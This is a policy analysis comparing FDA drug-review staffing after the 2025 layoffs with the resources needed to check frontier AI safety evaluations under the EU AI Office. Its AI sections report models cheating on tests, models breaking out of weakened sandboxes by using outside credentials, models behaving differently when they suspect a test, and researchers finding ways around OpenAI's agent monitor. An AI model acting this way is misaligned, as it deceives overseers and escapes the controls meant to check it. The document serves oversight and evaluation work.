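Companies gave a less favorable account. Fierce Biotech reported in late 2025 that the FDA had missed several review deadlines, postponed decisions and cancelled meetings about trial plans. FDA Law Blog, whose contributors are lawyers, advised companies in *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* to allow extra time even for strong applications and to involve lawyers early. These accounts can be consistent with the official figures, because a 90% goal allows several late decisions a year, and each one may matter a great deal to a small company with a single drug.

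The FDA's figures show no collapse in how promptly it handled meetings with developers, although the law firm Skadden forecast in April 2025, in *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products* (2025), that early advice to developers would suffer most. The goal for each task below is 90% on time, and the 2025 figures are preliminary.

| Task | Time allowed | On time, 2024 | On time, 2025 |
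|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting about a stalled programme | 30 days | 79% | 79% |
| Meeting before a first trial or an application | 60 days | 80% | 83% |
| Meeting at the end of a trial phase | 70 days | 83% | 91% |
| Other standard meeting (Type C) | 75 days | 87% | 87% |
| Written answer instead of a pre-trial or pre-application meeting | 60 days | 89% | 85% |
| Written answer instead of a Type C meeting | 75 days | 90% | 88% |
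| Reply to a company whose trial is on hold | 30 days | 91% | 89% |

The FDA says it improved its meeting performance despite losing staff. That is fair for meetings, but its written answers got slower. Replies about halted trials became only slightly less timely, but each late reply keeps a trial stopped and its patients waiting. The meeting figures also measure only when the agency schedules a meeting, not whether the meeting was cancelled or whether the staff who attended knew the answer.

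Robert Califf, who led the FDA twice, writes in *Federal Service* (Califf 2026) that the agency is mostly meeting its fee goals and that its basic decision-making is intact, but that companies have lost critical advice from seasoned experts. He also considers inspection and the monitoring of drugs already on sale depleted. His concession about the goals carries some weight because he is a strong critic of the layoffs. His view of safety monitoring does not match the staff-years in the earlier table, though those figures include paid leave and end in September 2025.

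### Rejections and the quality of decisions

An overworked agency can meet its goal dates by reading less carefully, so whether the FDA's decisions got worse matters more than whether it met those dates. There is little evidence so far on the quality of its decisions.

In the first round of review, the FDA approved 68% of the standard applications submitted in fiscal 2024, most of which came up for decision during the year of the layoffs. That was up from 56% for the previous year's applications and was the highest share in ten years. With only 80 to 100 standard applications a year, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in ten. The share for priority applications barely moved, from 77% to 76%.

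Even a real increase in the approval rate would be hard to interpret. Tired reviewers may approve more drugs because they find fewer faults, but better applications would also raise the rate. Tired reviewers may instead reject a drug because they have no time to settle a problem with the company before the goal date.

In mid-2025 the House Appropriations Committee was worried about the opposite trend, a rising share of first-round rejections. It asked for an analysis of the increase and of whether the FDA could have resolved the problems sooner, according to an item in Pink Sheet's *CDER, CBER Post FY 2023 Employee Gains*. That July the agency sent complete response letters for three regenerative medicines, a group that includes cell and gene therapies. Pink Sheet's *User Fee Goal Dates* noted that the agency appeared to be revisiting earlier agreements on accelerated approval. Companies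 plan trials costing many millions of dollars around such agreements, and they lose a good deal if the official who made one leaves. But the new official may be right, and the cases of aducanumab and eteplirsen are reasons not to assume that the more permissive reading of a surrogate endpoint was the sound one.

Safety problems will eventually provide better evidence, but many appear only years after a drug's launch. Until then, outsiders may have less information. The FDA had begun to publish its complete response letters, which let doctors and investors compare its reasons for a rejection with the company's account. It appears to have paused publication in November 2026, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

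### Turnover at the top

Senior officials left as well. Peter Marks, the head of the biologics centre, resigned in March 2025, and Fierce Biotech cited reports that Makary, the new commissioner, had approved Kennedy's efforts to push Marks out. Citeline reported that Michael Rogers, the head of inspections, retired that spring. George Tidmarsh resigned as director of the drug centre in November 2025, and his successor, Richard Pazdur, decided within weeks to retire.

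Makary resigned in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner in May. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton as commissioner in August and withdrew the nomination in November. At the end of that month, Kennedy named Sara Brenner, who had served once before as acting commissioner, to replace Diamantas. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term. Kennedy also appointed Jeffrey Vacirca deputy commissioner for drugs, according to RAPS's *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*.

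Senior officials settle the disputes that reviewers cannot, so this turnover affects individual drugs. A statistician who objects to an approval needs to know who will hear the objection and whether that person will still be there at the goal date. New leaders also start new programs. Makary launched a voucher that promised selected companies a review in one or two months, and the agency began awarding vouchers while it was losing staff. Reviewers who rush one application through presumably have less time for the others. Liu reports that the agency quietly shelved the program after Makary left.

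### Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a generative AI tool for tasks such as summarising side-effect reports, comparing drug labels and writing code. CNN reported the following month that employees had found it citing studies that did not exist. Their accounts don't show how often this happened, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

How much time such a tool saves depends on how easily a reviewer can check its work. A reviewer can quickly recheck a comparison of two drug labels by eye. But if Elsa summarises 400 side-effect reports and leaves out the one case of liver failure, only someone who goes through all 400 reports will notice. A reviewer who has taken on a departed colleague's files is the least likely to do that.

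The public also has less information about the agency's technology plans. The fee agreement called for the FDA to keep an up-to-date public strategy for data and technology. The FDA stopped doing so, explaining that Makary wanted shared systems and AI across the whole agency and that any published strategy would quickly become obsolete. It gave companies quarterly updates instead.

### Why payroll rose as staff fell

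In the renewal talks on 19 February 2026, industry negotiators asked why they were paying more for fewer people. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that payroll funded by prescription drug fees rose nearly 6%, from $918 million to $972 million.

The FDA answered that it had paid departing staff for unused leave, given severance to those it laid off, and hired people in 2024 and early 2025, before the cuts. It also mentioned a 5.2% pay rise in 2024, but this explains little. Federal pay rises start in January, so nine months of fiscal 2024 already included it, and a full year would have added only a little over 1%. Hiring explains more, since paid staff-years in the programme rose by 3%, from 5,001 to 5,153, though that total includes leave. Companies' fees therefore went partly to reviewers who had stopped reviewing, and severance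 payments could continue until July 2026.

The agency cut operating costs paid from fees by a third, from $254 million to $168 million, so it spent slightly less overall while collecting more. The FDA did not have permission to hire, though it had the money to do so, as its unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million.

The legal spending triggers were easily met in fiscal 2025. Congress appropriated $3.52 billion for salaries and expenses, against a required minimum of $1.59 billion. The FDA spent $399 million of appropriated money on drug review, against a minimum of $288 million. There was more concern about the smaller programme for biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs. That programme has often come close to missing its own spending minimum, and layoffs can reduce the appropriated money an agency spends on review. Citeline reported fears that a miss could cost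 the FDA the programme's fee revenue and expose staff to fines or jail.

Both triggers for prescription drugs are set in dollars, so an administration can meet them while dismissing reviewers. Congress could have cut the FDA's appropriation by more than half in 2025 and still met the first trigger.

Fees kept money flowing to drug review through a chaotic year, and the law prevented the government from spending it elsewhere. The goal dates gave the remaining managers a strong reason to put staff on applications first. Work without a deadline that companies watch, such as inspection and informal advice, had less protection. But the fees could not stop the health secretary from dismissing staff or the president from freezing their posts, because reviewers are government employees even though companies pay for them.

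In the talks, the FDA agreed to publish quarterly updates on hiring, including its progress in restaffing the programme. These should at least show whether the agency is using the unspent money to replace the reviewers it lost.

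## What it takes to check a frontier developer's safety evaluations

An FDA review team works with a standard data format and statistical methods long established in medicine. A reviewer of a frontier AI model has a list of what the developer must hand over, but no agreed way to check that material. How much staff, access and money the reviewer needs depends mainly on how much they do beyond reading it.

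### What a Model Report contains

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, that cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant text, sets out what signatories must include in each Model Report:

- a general description of the model, how the company trained it, how people use it, and how it is supposed to behave
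- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that would stop being true, and how the company decided to go ahead
- estimates of each systemic risk, and all test results relevant to understanding it, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any particular runs that matter for understanding a risk
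- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
- the safety and security measures in place, including the limitations of the safety measures
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discovery that changes the wider risks

Small companies can give less detail. Otherwise, a signatory can black out only what national security law requires. The signatory must supply the file by the time it puts the model on the market. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version with the justification. An AI reviewer may therefore start reading on launch day, whereas a drug company must wait for the FDA's decision before it can sell a drug.

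Most of this is the company's own description of its work, and the five random samples are the main raw data. If a model does something dangerous in 3% of its runs on a test, five random samples have about a 14% chance of including such a run, and a reviewer would need about 100 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the signatory then has to provide enough of them. But someone at the office has to decide which tests to ask about and then read the samples.

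### Four depths of checking

A reviewer can read the Model Report, reanalyse the logs of the developer's tests, rerun those tests, or design new ones. The table's figure of 20 business days is the Code's example of a suitable period for most evaluations. The other times are rough estimates based on published cases.

| Depth | Staff | Access | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | A few specialists in the risk and in testing | The unredacted file and answers to questions | Almost none | Days to weeks |
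| Reanalyse the logs | Also statisticians and programmers | Every run, score and grading instruction | Modest | Weeks |
| Rerun the tests | Also engineers to rebuild the set-up | The model, with and without safeguards, and the test code | Thousands of dollars or far more | About 20 business days |
| Design new tests | Also subject experts and human participants | The same, plus the model's reasoning and details of its training | The most | Weeks to many months |

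A careful reader can notice when a conclusion is more reassuring than the numbers behind it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version of the August 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

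METR also had much other confidential data from Anthropic when it made that judgement. With the file alone, a reviewer can look for missing tests and for conclusions that don't follow, but has to take the results on trust. Asking the developer questions helps a little. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. The answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A checklist costs almost nothing, but it works only if the company answers honestly, so it is probably more useful to a regulator that can punish a false answer.

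### Reanalysing logs

A log records each step of a test run, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, the commands it issued and the score. With complete logs, a reviewer can recount the results, regrade them and exclude runs in which the software broke. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR found many cases of cheating, and the review also helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

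METR publishes much of its own data, so outsiders have been able to check its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data using almost entirely AI-written code. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised them by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

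Neither reanalysis needed a large team or access to a model. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could have biased the results, and had to ask METR for data that a regulator could demand.

Work inside a company takes longer. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours on a single question about one company, or a seventh of the time the FDA spends on an average application for a new active ingredient.

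METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Other defensible analyses of the benchmark scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. An FDA statistician also varies a company's assumptions to see how much the result changes, but seldom has so much freedom in choosing them.

METR's access also had limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.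 Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR much as they would have to trust a regulator.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has some of the same reasons to be agreeable as an agency that depends on the company's fees. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

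### Rerunning tests and designing new ones

Rerunning a developer's evaluations can expose software faults, lucky results and runs that the developer left out. The reviewer needs the same model, tools and instructions as the developer, and buying ordinary access may not be enough. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A reviewer who tested Fable for dangerous skills would partly be measuring those safeguards.

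The computing can be cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). If one test run takes in 500,000 tokens and produces 50,000, it costs $6, and 1,000 runs cost $6,000. A task that takes a model all day might use a hundred times as many tokens per run, so 1,000 runs would cost $600,000.

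Time is often scarcer. Under a 2026 executive order, participating US developers give the government up to 30 days with certain models before releasing them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Code's 20 business days would use up nearly all of that, leaving almost no time to dispute the results. METR tests public models without any such deadline, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some releases.

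Rerunning a developer's tests repeats any flaw in their design. A reviewer who doubts the design has to write new tests and do independent elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. If the developer's testers gave up too early, a model can look safer than it is. The Future of Life Institute's text of the Code requires developers to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. An outside team can check this only by trying to elicit more from the model than the developer did.

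Some new tests also need people. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. Random assignment makes this a much fairer comparison than asking staff how much AI helps them, although the pilot covered only one task.

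Other tests need access to a company's own defences. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways around the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A regulator would need to budget for a second visit to check such fixes.

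### Why measurement is getting harder

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models are quickly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. In METR's original chart, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR has since had to add much longer tasks. Longer tasks cost more because test designers need people to attempt them to establish how hard they are. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of two people attempting each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, which takes at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons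 kept doubling every four months, then four months after one model solved half of these tasks, its successor would solve half of a set of 64-hour tasks.

When AI models pass nearly every task in an old set, their scores depend on the few they fail, and small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in METR's statistical model lowered recent AI models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

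The reanalysis of METR's data suggests that AI can take over some of the reviewer's work, but AI was much less useful for designing tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to propose new evaluations and its staff judged none of the proposals useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, an agency that replaced expert staff with AI would be weakest at the work that most needs judgement.

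Some basic methods are also unfinished. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists understanding better how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in the real world as one of its aims. METR was still developing ways to measure how well automated monitoring of AI behaviour works.

### A worked example

Outsiders cannot see the confidential files, but public system cards contain similar results. In November 2026 Anthropic reported on a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

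Assume that each model faced 1,000 scenarios. That number is realistic, since *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of an Anthropic system card, describes a behavioural audit with about 1,150. Model A then broke out 31 times and Model B 33 times. The usual 95% margin of error for Model A is:

1.96 × √(0.031 × 0.969 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

The true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.0% to 4.2%, so the test doesn't show whether Model A is safer than Model B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points (80% power, in statistical terms), a reviewer would need this many scenarios for each model:

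(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 121,000

At $6 a run, that would cost over $700,000 for Model A alone. Nobody should pay it, because so small a difference hardly matters.

Even 50 scenarios per model would show the gap between Model A and Model C, with about two breakouts against about 20. For smaller differences, 1,000 scenarios is a rather small test. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.1% to about 5.7%, but would often miss a smaller rise.

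These calculations treat the scenarios as independent. In the audit that *Section 4a* summarises, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions, about two per scenario. Two runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results, so counting them as independent evidence makes the margin of error too small.

### Doubts that more runs cannot settle

The choice of scenarios matters more than their number. Testing a model on a thousand versions of one office task reveals little about how it behaves in a hospital network. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that Model A stays within boundaries in general, or that its training included situations very similar to the test. Training records and scenarios the developer had never seen would help distinguish between these explanations.

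Someone also has to decide what counts as breaking out, such as whether to include a model that opens an outside file by accident, reports it and stops. Developers often use another AI model as the grader, and its errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 100 runs that had no breakout, about ten of the 31 reported breakouts would be mistakes. If it missed half of the real breakouts, the true rate would be about twice as high as reported. The best argument for demanding logs is that a reviewer can use them to regrade a sample of runs and estimate both kinds of error.

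The third doubt is whether the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic looked for this in its behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, the readings suggested that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, another Claude model. The post criticises the system card for giving almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

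The effect could be large. Suppose Model A had also suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and behaved perfectly in those. Its 31 breakouts would then have come from the other 570, a rate of 5.4%. If it had suspected a test in 90% of them, the rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below that of Model C. A model might also break out more often when it thinks the scenario isn't real, and then 3.1% would overstate the danger. Running more scenarios of the same kind would make the overall rate more precise, but it wouldn't separate the scenarios where the model suspected a test from those where it didn't.

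### Choices about what counts as safe

Developers make many such decisions, which can look like technical details. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, takes an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks in capability tests, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose the model solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 20. Its score is 70% by OpenAI's rule, 50% if refusals count as failures, and 62.5% if the tester leaves them out.

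OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, because it risks overstating a danger rather than missing it. Martino Lena accepts that the rule is defensible and that OpenAI disclosed it, but objects that nothing marked it as a choice between two kinds of error, and that the Code lets companies decide which of their judgements to explain. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements, so that each company must explain its decision at every point. The office could then compare companies without setting one safety standard for all of them.

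This seems worth doing, mainly because it would save reviewers time. A small team could see that one developer counts refusals as successes and another as failures, without searching two long files. Checking whether either had applied its rule correctly would still require logs. Companies might also write polished paragraphs for every heading, which the office would have to read.

Governments can also define safety in secret. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the US executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, who could catch errors and do not depend on developers' money.

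FDA statisticians can use established answers to several of these problems. The drug company writes its analysis plan in advance, which makes a later change in the grading easy to spot. Patients in trials, and often their doctors, also aren't told who is getting the drug, since people behave differently when they know. Testers have no equally dependable way to hide a test from a model. A Model Report doesn't have to include an analysis plan written in advance, but the next version of the Code could require one with little extra work. The plan would specify how to count refusals, for example.

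Drug reviewers also have more time, and the product they review stays the same, while the Code generally requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. But an AI reviewer with access to the model can repeat many tests in a week, whereas the FDA can't repeat a three-year trial to check the result.

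## The EU AI Office: legal power with a small technical team

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand the test logs and model access that a reviewer needs to check a developer's results. Until then it could only ask for them. The unit that examines the most advanced models has about 40 people.

### What the office can compel

The EU's AI Act gives the office three main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as increasingly severe steps.

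Article 91 lets the office require technical documentation, summaries of training data, Model Reports and other evidence that a company complies. Under Article 92, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are not enough or if its scientific advisers formally alert it to a systemic risk. The company must then provide access, including to source code if the office asks for it. Article 93 lets the office order a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

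The office may open a "structured dialogue" before it demands access or orders changes, so that the company can explain its testing and safeguards. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it settles competition cases. This is quicker than litigation, but the office still has to judge whether a promised safeguard will work, and the company will usually know far more about it.

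Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The same ceiling applies to companies that ignore a request, give misleading answers or refuse access. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists these failures under the 3% ceiling, but Christoph gives 1% of turnover. Under either ceiling, misleading the office is riskier for a developer than misleading METR.

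The office can also interview company staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. An employee could use it to report that the company left a worrying test out of its Model Report, an omission that even an expert reader would struggle to notice.

### From a Model Report to an order

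The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to finish reading a Model Report. If the office does nothing, the model stays on the market.

Suppose a company reports that its new model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, below the company's own limit of 50%. Operations staff log the file and look for inconsistencies and missed deadlines, two duties listed in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). A cybersecurity specialist then has to decide whether to believe the 40%, which depends on whether the testers gave the model good tools and enough time. Someone who has never run such a test may not know what to look for.

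The specialist asks for the logs, informally at first and under Article 91 if the company stalls. Suppose the logs show that the testers stopped every attempt after an hour, while the model was still making progress. The office now has a reason to run its own evaluation under Article 92. Its staff must choose the tasks, time limit and computing budget, or find an outside team that can. The evaluators give the model a day for each task, and it completes 60% of them.

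The office still has to decide how to respond to the result. The danger depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards hold and what attackers can already do with other models. Lawyers can draft an order under Article 93, but they need a specialist to tell them whether stricter filters would be enough or whether the company should limit the model to customers it has vetted. The company can use its own experts to challenge the decision in the EU's courts, so the office has to document its tests well enough to defend them.

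If an AI Office team is short of time, it can put a report aside, and probably nobody outside would know. An FDA team, by contrast, has a goal date, and the company will notice if the agency misses it.

Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice take more work to review because they must show compliance in some other way. The Commission has said it will send them more requests for information. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent non-signatory.

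### How many people do the work

Published staff counts differ mostly because they cover different groups. According to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, the office had about 85 people in late 2024, and only around 30 of them worked on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 on that work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the total had passed 125 by autumn 2025 and that the office planned to add 35 by the end of the year. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for another 53. Yet in 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament the total was just over 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Either hiring fell well behind the plans or departures offset much of it.

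Many of the office's 140 staff do not check models. According to the OECD, the office also represents the Commission in international forums on AI, and the European Commission lists promoting AI innovation among its tasks. The closest equivalent to an FDA review team is the AI safety unit. Virkkunen said it had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that the unit that evaluates models, presumably the same one, had 36. Some staff may have left between the two counts, or Virkkunen's may include people on loan.

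The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That leaves 30 to 35 in the compliance unit, depending on which count of the safety unit is right.

The Commission has advertised about 40 more contract posts across the two units for 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. McNeil reported in July that the office was adding 38 people, probably through the same recruitment. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. The AI Office might therefore lack the money to fill posts it has permission to fill, whereas the FDA in 2025 had money from fees but no permission to hire.

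How far these people stretch depends on how many models they have to review. As a rough guess, assume that ten companies provide models with systemic risk and that each releases three a year, making 30 new Model Reports. Assume also that staff spend 30% of their paid time on those reports. The rest goes on updates to older reports, incidents, information requests, new testing methods, meetings and leave. If a staff-year is 2,080 hours, as at the FDA, a unit of 40 has:

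40 × 2,080 × 0.30 ÷ 30 ≈ 830 hours per new model

| Team | Staff | Staff per provider | Hours per new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unit, July press count | 36 | 3.6 | 750 |
| Safety unit, Commission's count | 40 | 4 | 830 |
| Safety and compliance units | 71 | 7.1 | 1,480 |
| Both units with the planned 2027 posts | 111 | 11.1 | 2,310 |
| Target for 2030 proposed by Pour Demain | 160 | 16 | 3,330 |

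At 830 hours per model, the unit would spend less than a ninth of the time the FDA spends on an average application for a new active ingredient, and less than the roughly 1,100 hours METR spent on one question about one company. The FDA comparison probably exaggerates the shortage, because a developer's successive models have much in common. The hours per model would double if companies released half as many. But if the unit divided 830 hours equally among four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, each would get about five weeks of one person's time.

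These figures cover only the models with systemic risk. The office sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, and the two units have just over two people per provider. Since August the office has had sole responsibility for some AI systems as well as models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. These systems include products that a company builds on its own model, along with AI inside very large online platforms.

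The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and, Christoph reports, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article that compares it with the count of 36. A staff of 160 would be more than four times that count and slightly more than double the 71 people in both units. The posts planned for 2027 would close almost half the gap between 71 and 160.

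The target does not look excessive, since on the assumptions above even 160 people would have less than half as much time for each model as the FDA has for each new drug. The mix of skills matters as much as the number of staff. If most of the new posts went to lawyers and paralegals, the office could send more requests but would be no better at understanding the replies.

### Pay, contracts and slow hiring

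Transformer found that the AI Office advertised jobs at salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to compete. The office's budget of €46.5 million was less than half of what the British AI Security Institute started with.

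Recruits must be EU citizens, and officials feel some pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, about 19 months later.

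Specialists must also pass general civil-service tests. Candidates for the 2027 contract posts take multiple-choice tests on a computer. A separate competition in autumn 2026, for AI and cybersecurity experts across the EU institutions, tested verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning as well as specialist knowledge and writing, according to the Dutch foreign ministry's notice *ICT selectieprocedure (AD8) voor AI en cybersecurity experts bij de EU* (2026). Such tests guard against favouritism, but an abstract reasoning score is weak evidence that someone can spot a badly run evaluation.

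Even so, the office has attracted some strong people. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But in 2025 at least two staff left the AI Office for the British institute.

The new contracts may make it harder to keep people, because they last one year and the Commission can extend them to six years at most. A specialist who joins in 2027 will have to find another job by 2033, quite possibly at a company the office supervises. At the FDA, people move to industry for better pay, but the AI Office's contracts require them to leave. The Commission says its conflict-of-interest rules will apply to the posts.

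### Borrowed expertise

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the formal alerts that allow the office to evaluate a model, and its members can carry out the evaluation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that its members serve for two years from June 2026. Most of them presumably have other jobs, so the panel adds much less capacity than 60 full-time reviewers would.

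Abate supports the office's testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a longer version of the announcement, says he is known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps with testing. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September 2026 ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model months before the AI Office could compel access.

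Outside evaluators could save the office the most time, because it would have less work to repeat if it trusted their findings. The AI Office has therefore proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They would need to understand the risk they are assessing, know how to test for it, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. They broadly welcomed it but raised some concerns, and the office says its views may change as the field develops.

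The office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators would work inside a developer for an extended period. They would have access similar to an employee's to the developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents. They would not be Commission officials, although the office might grade them. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027.

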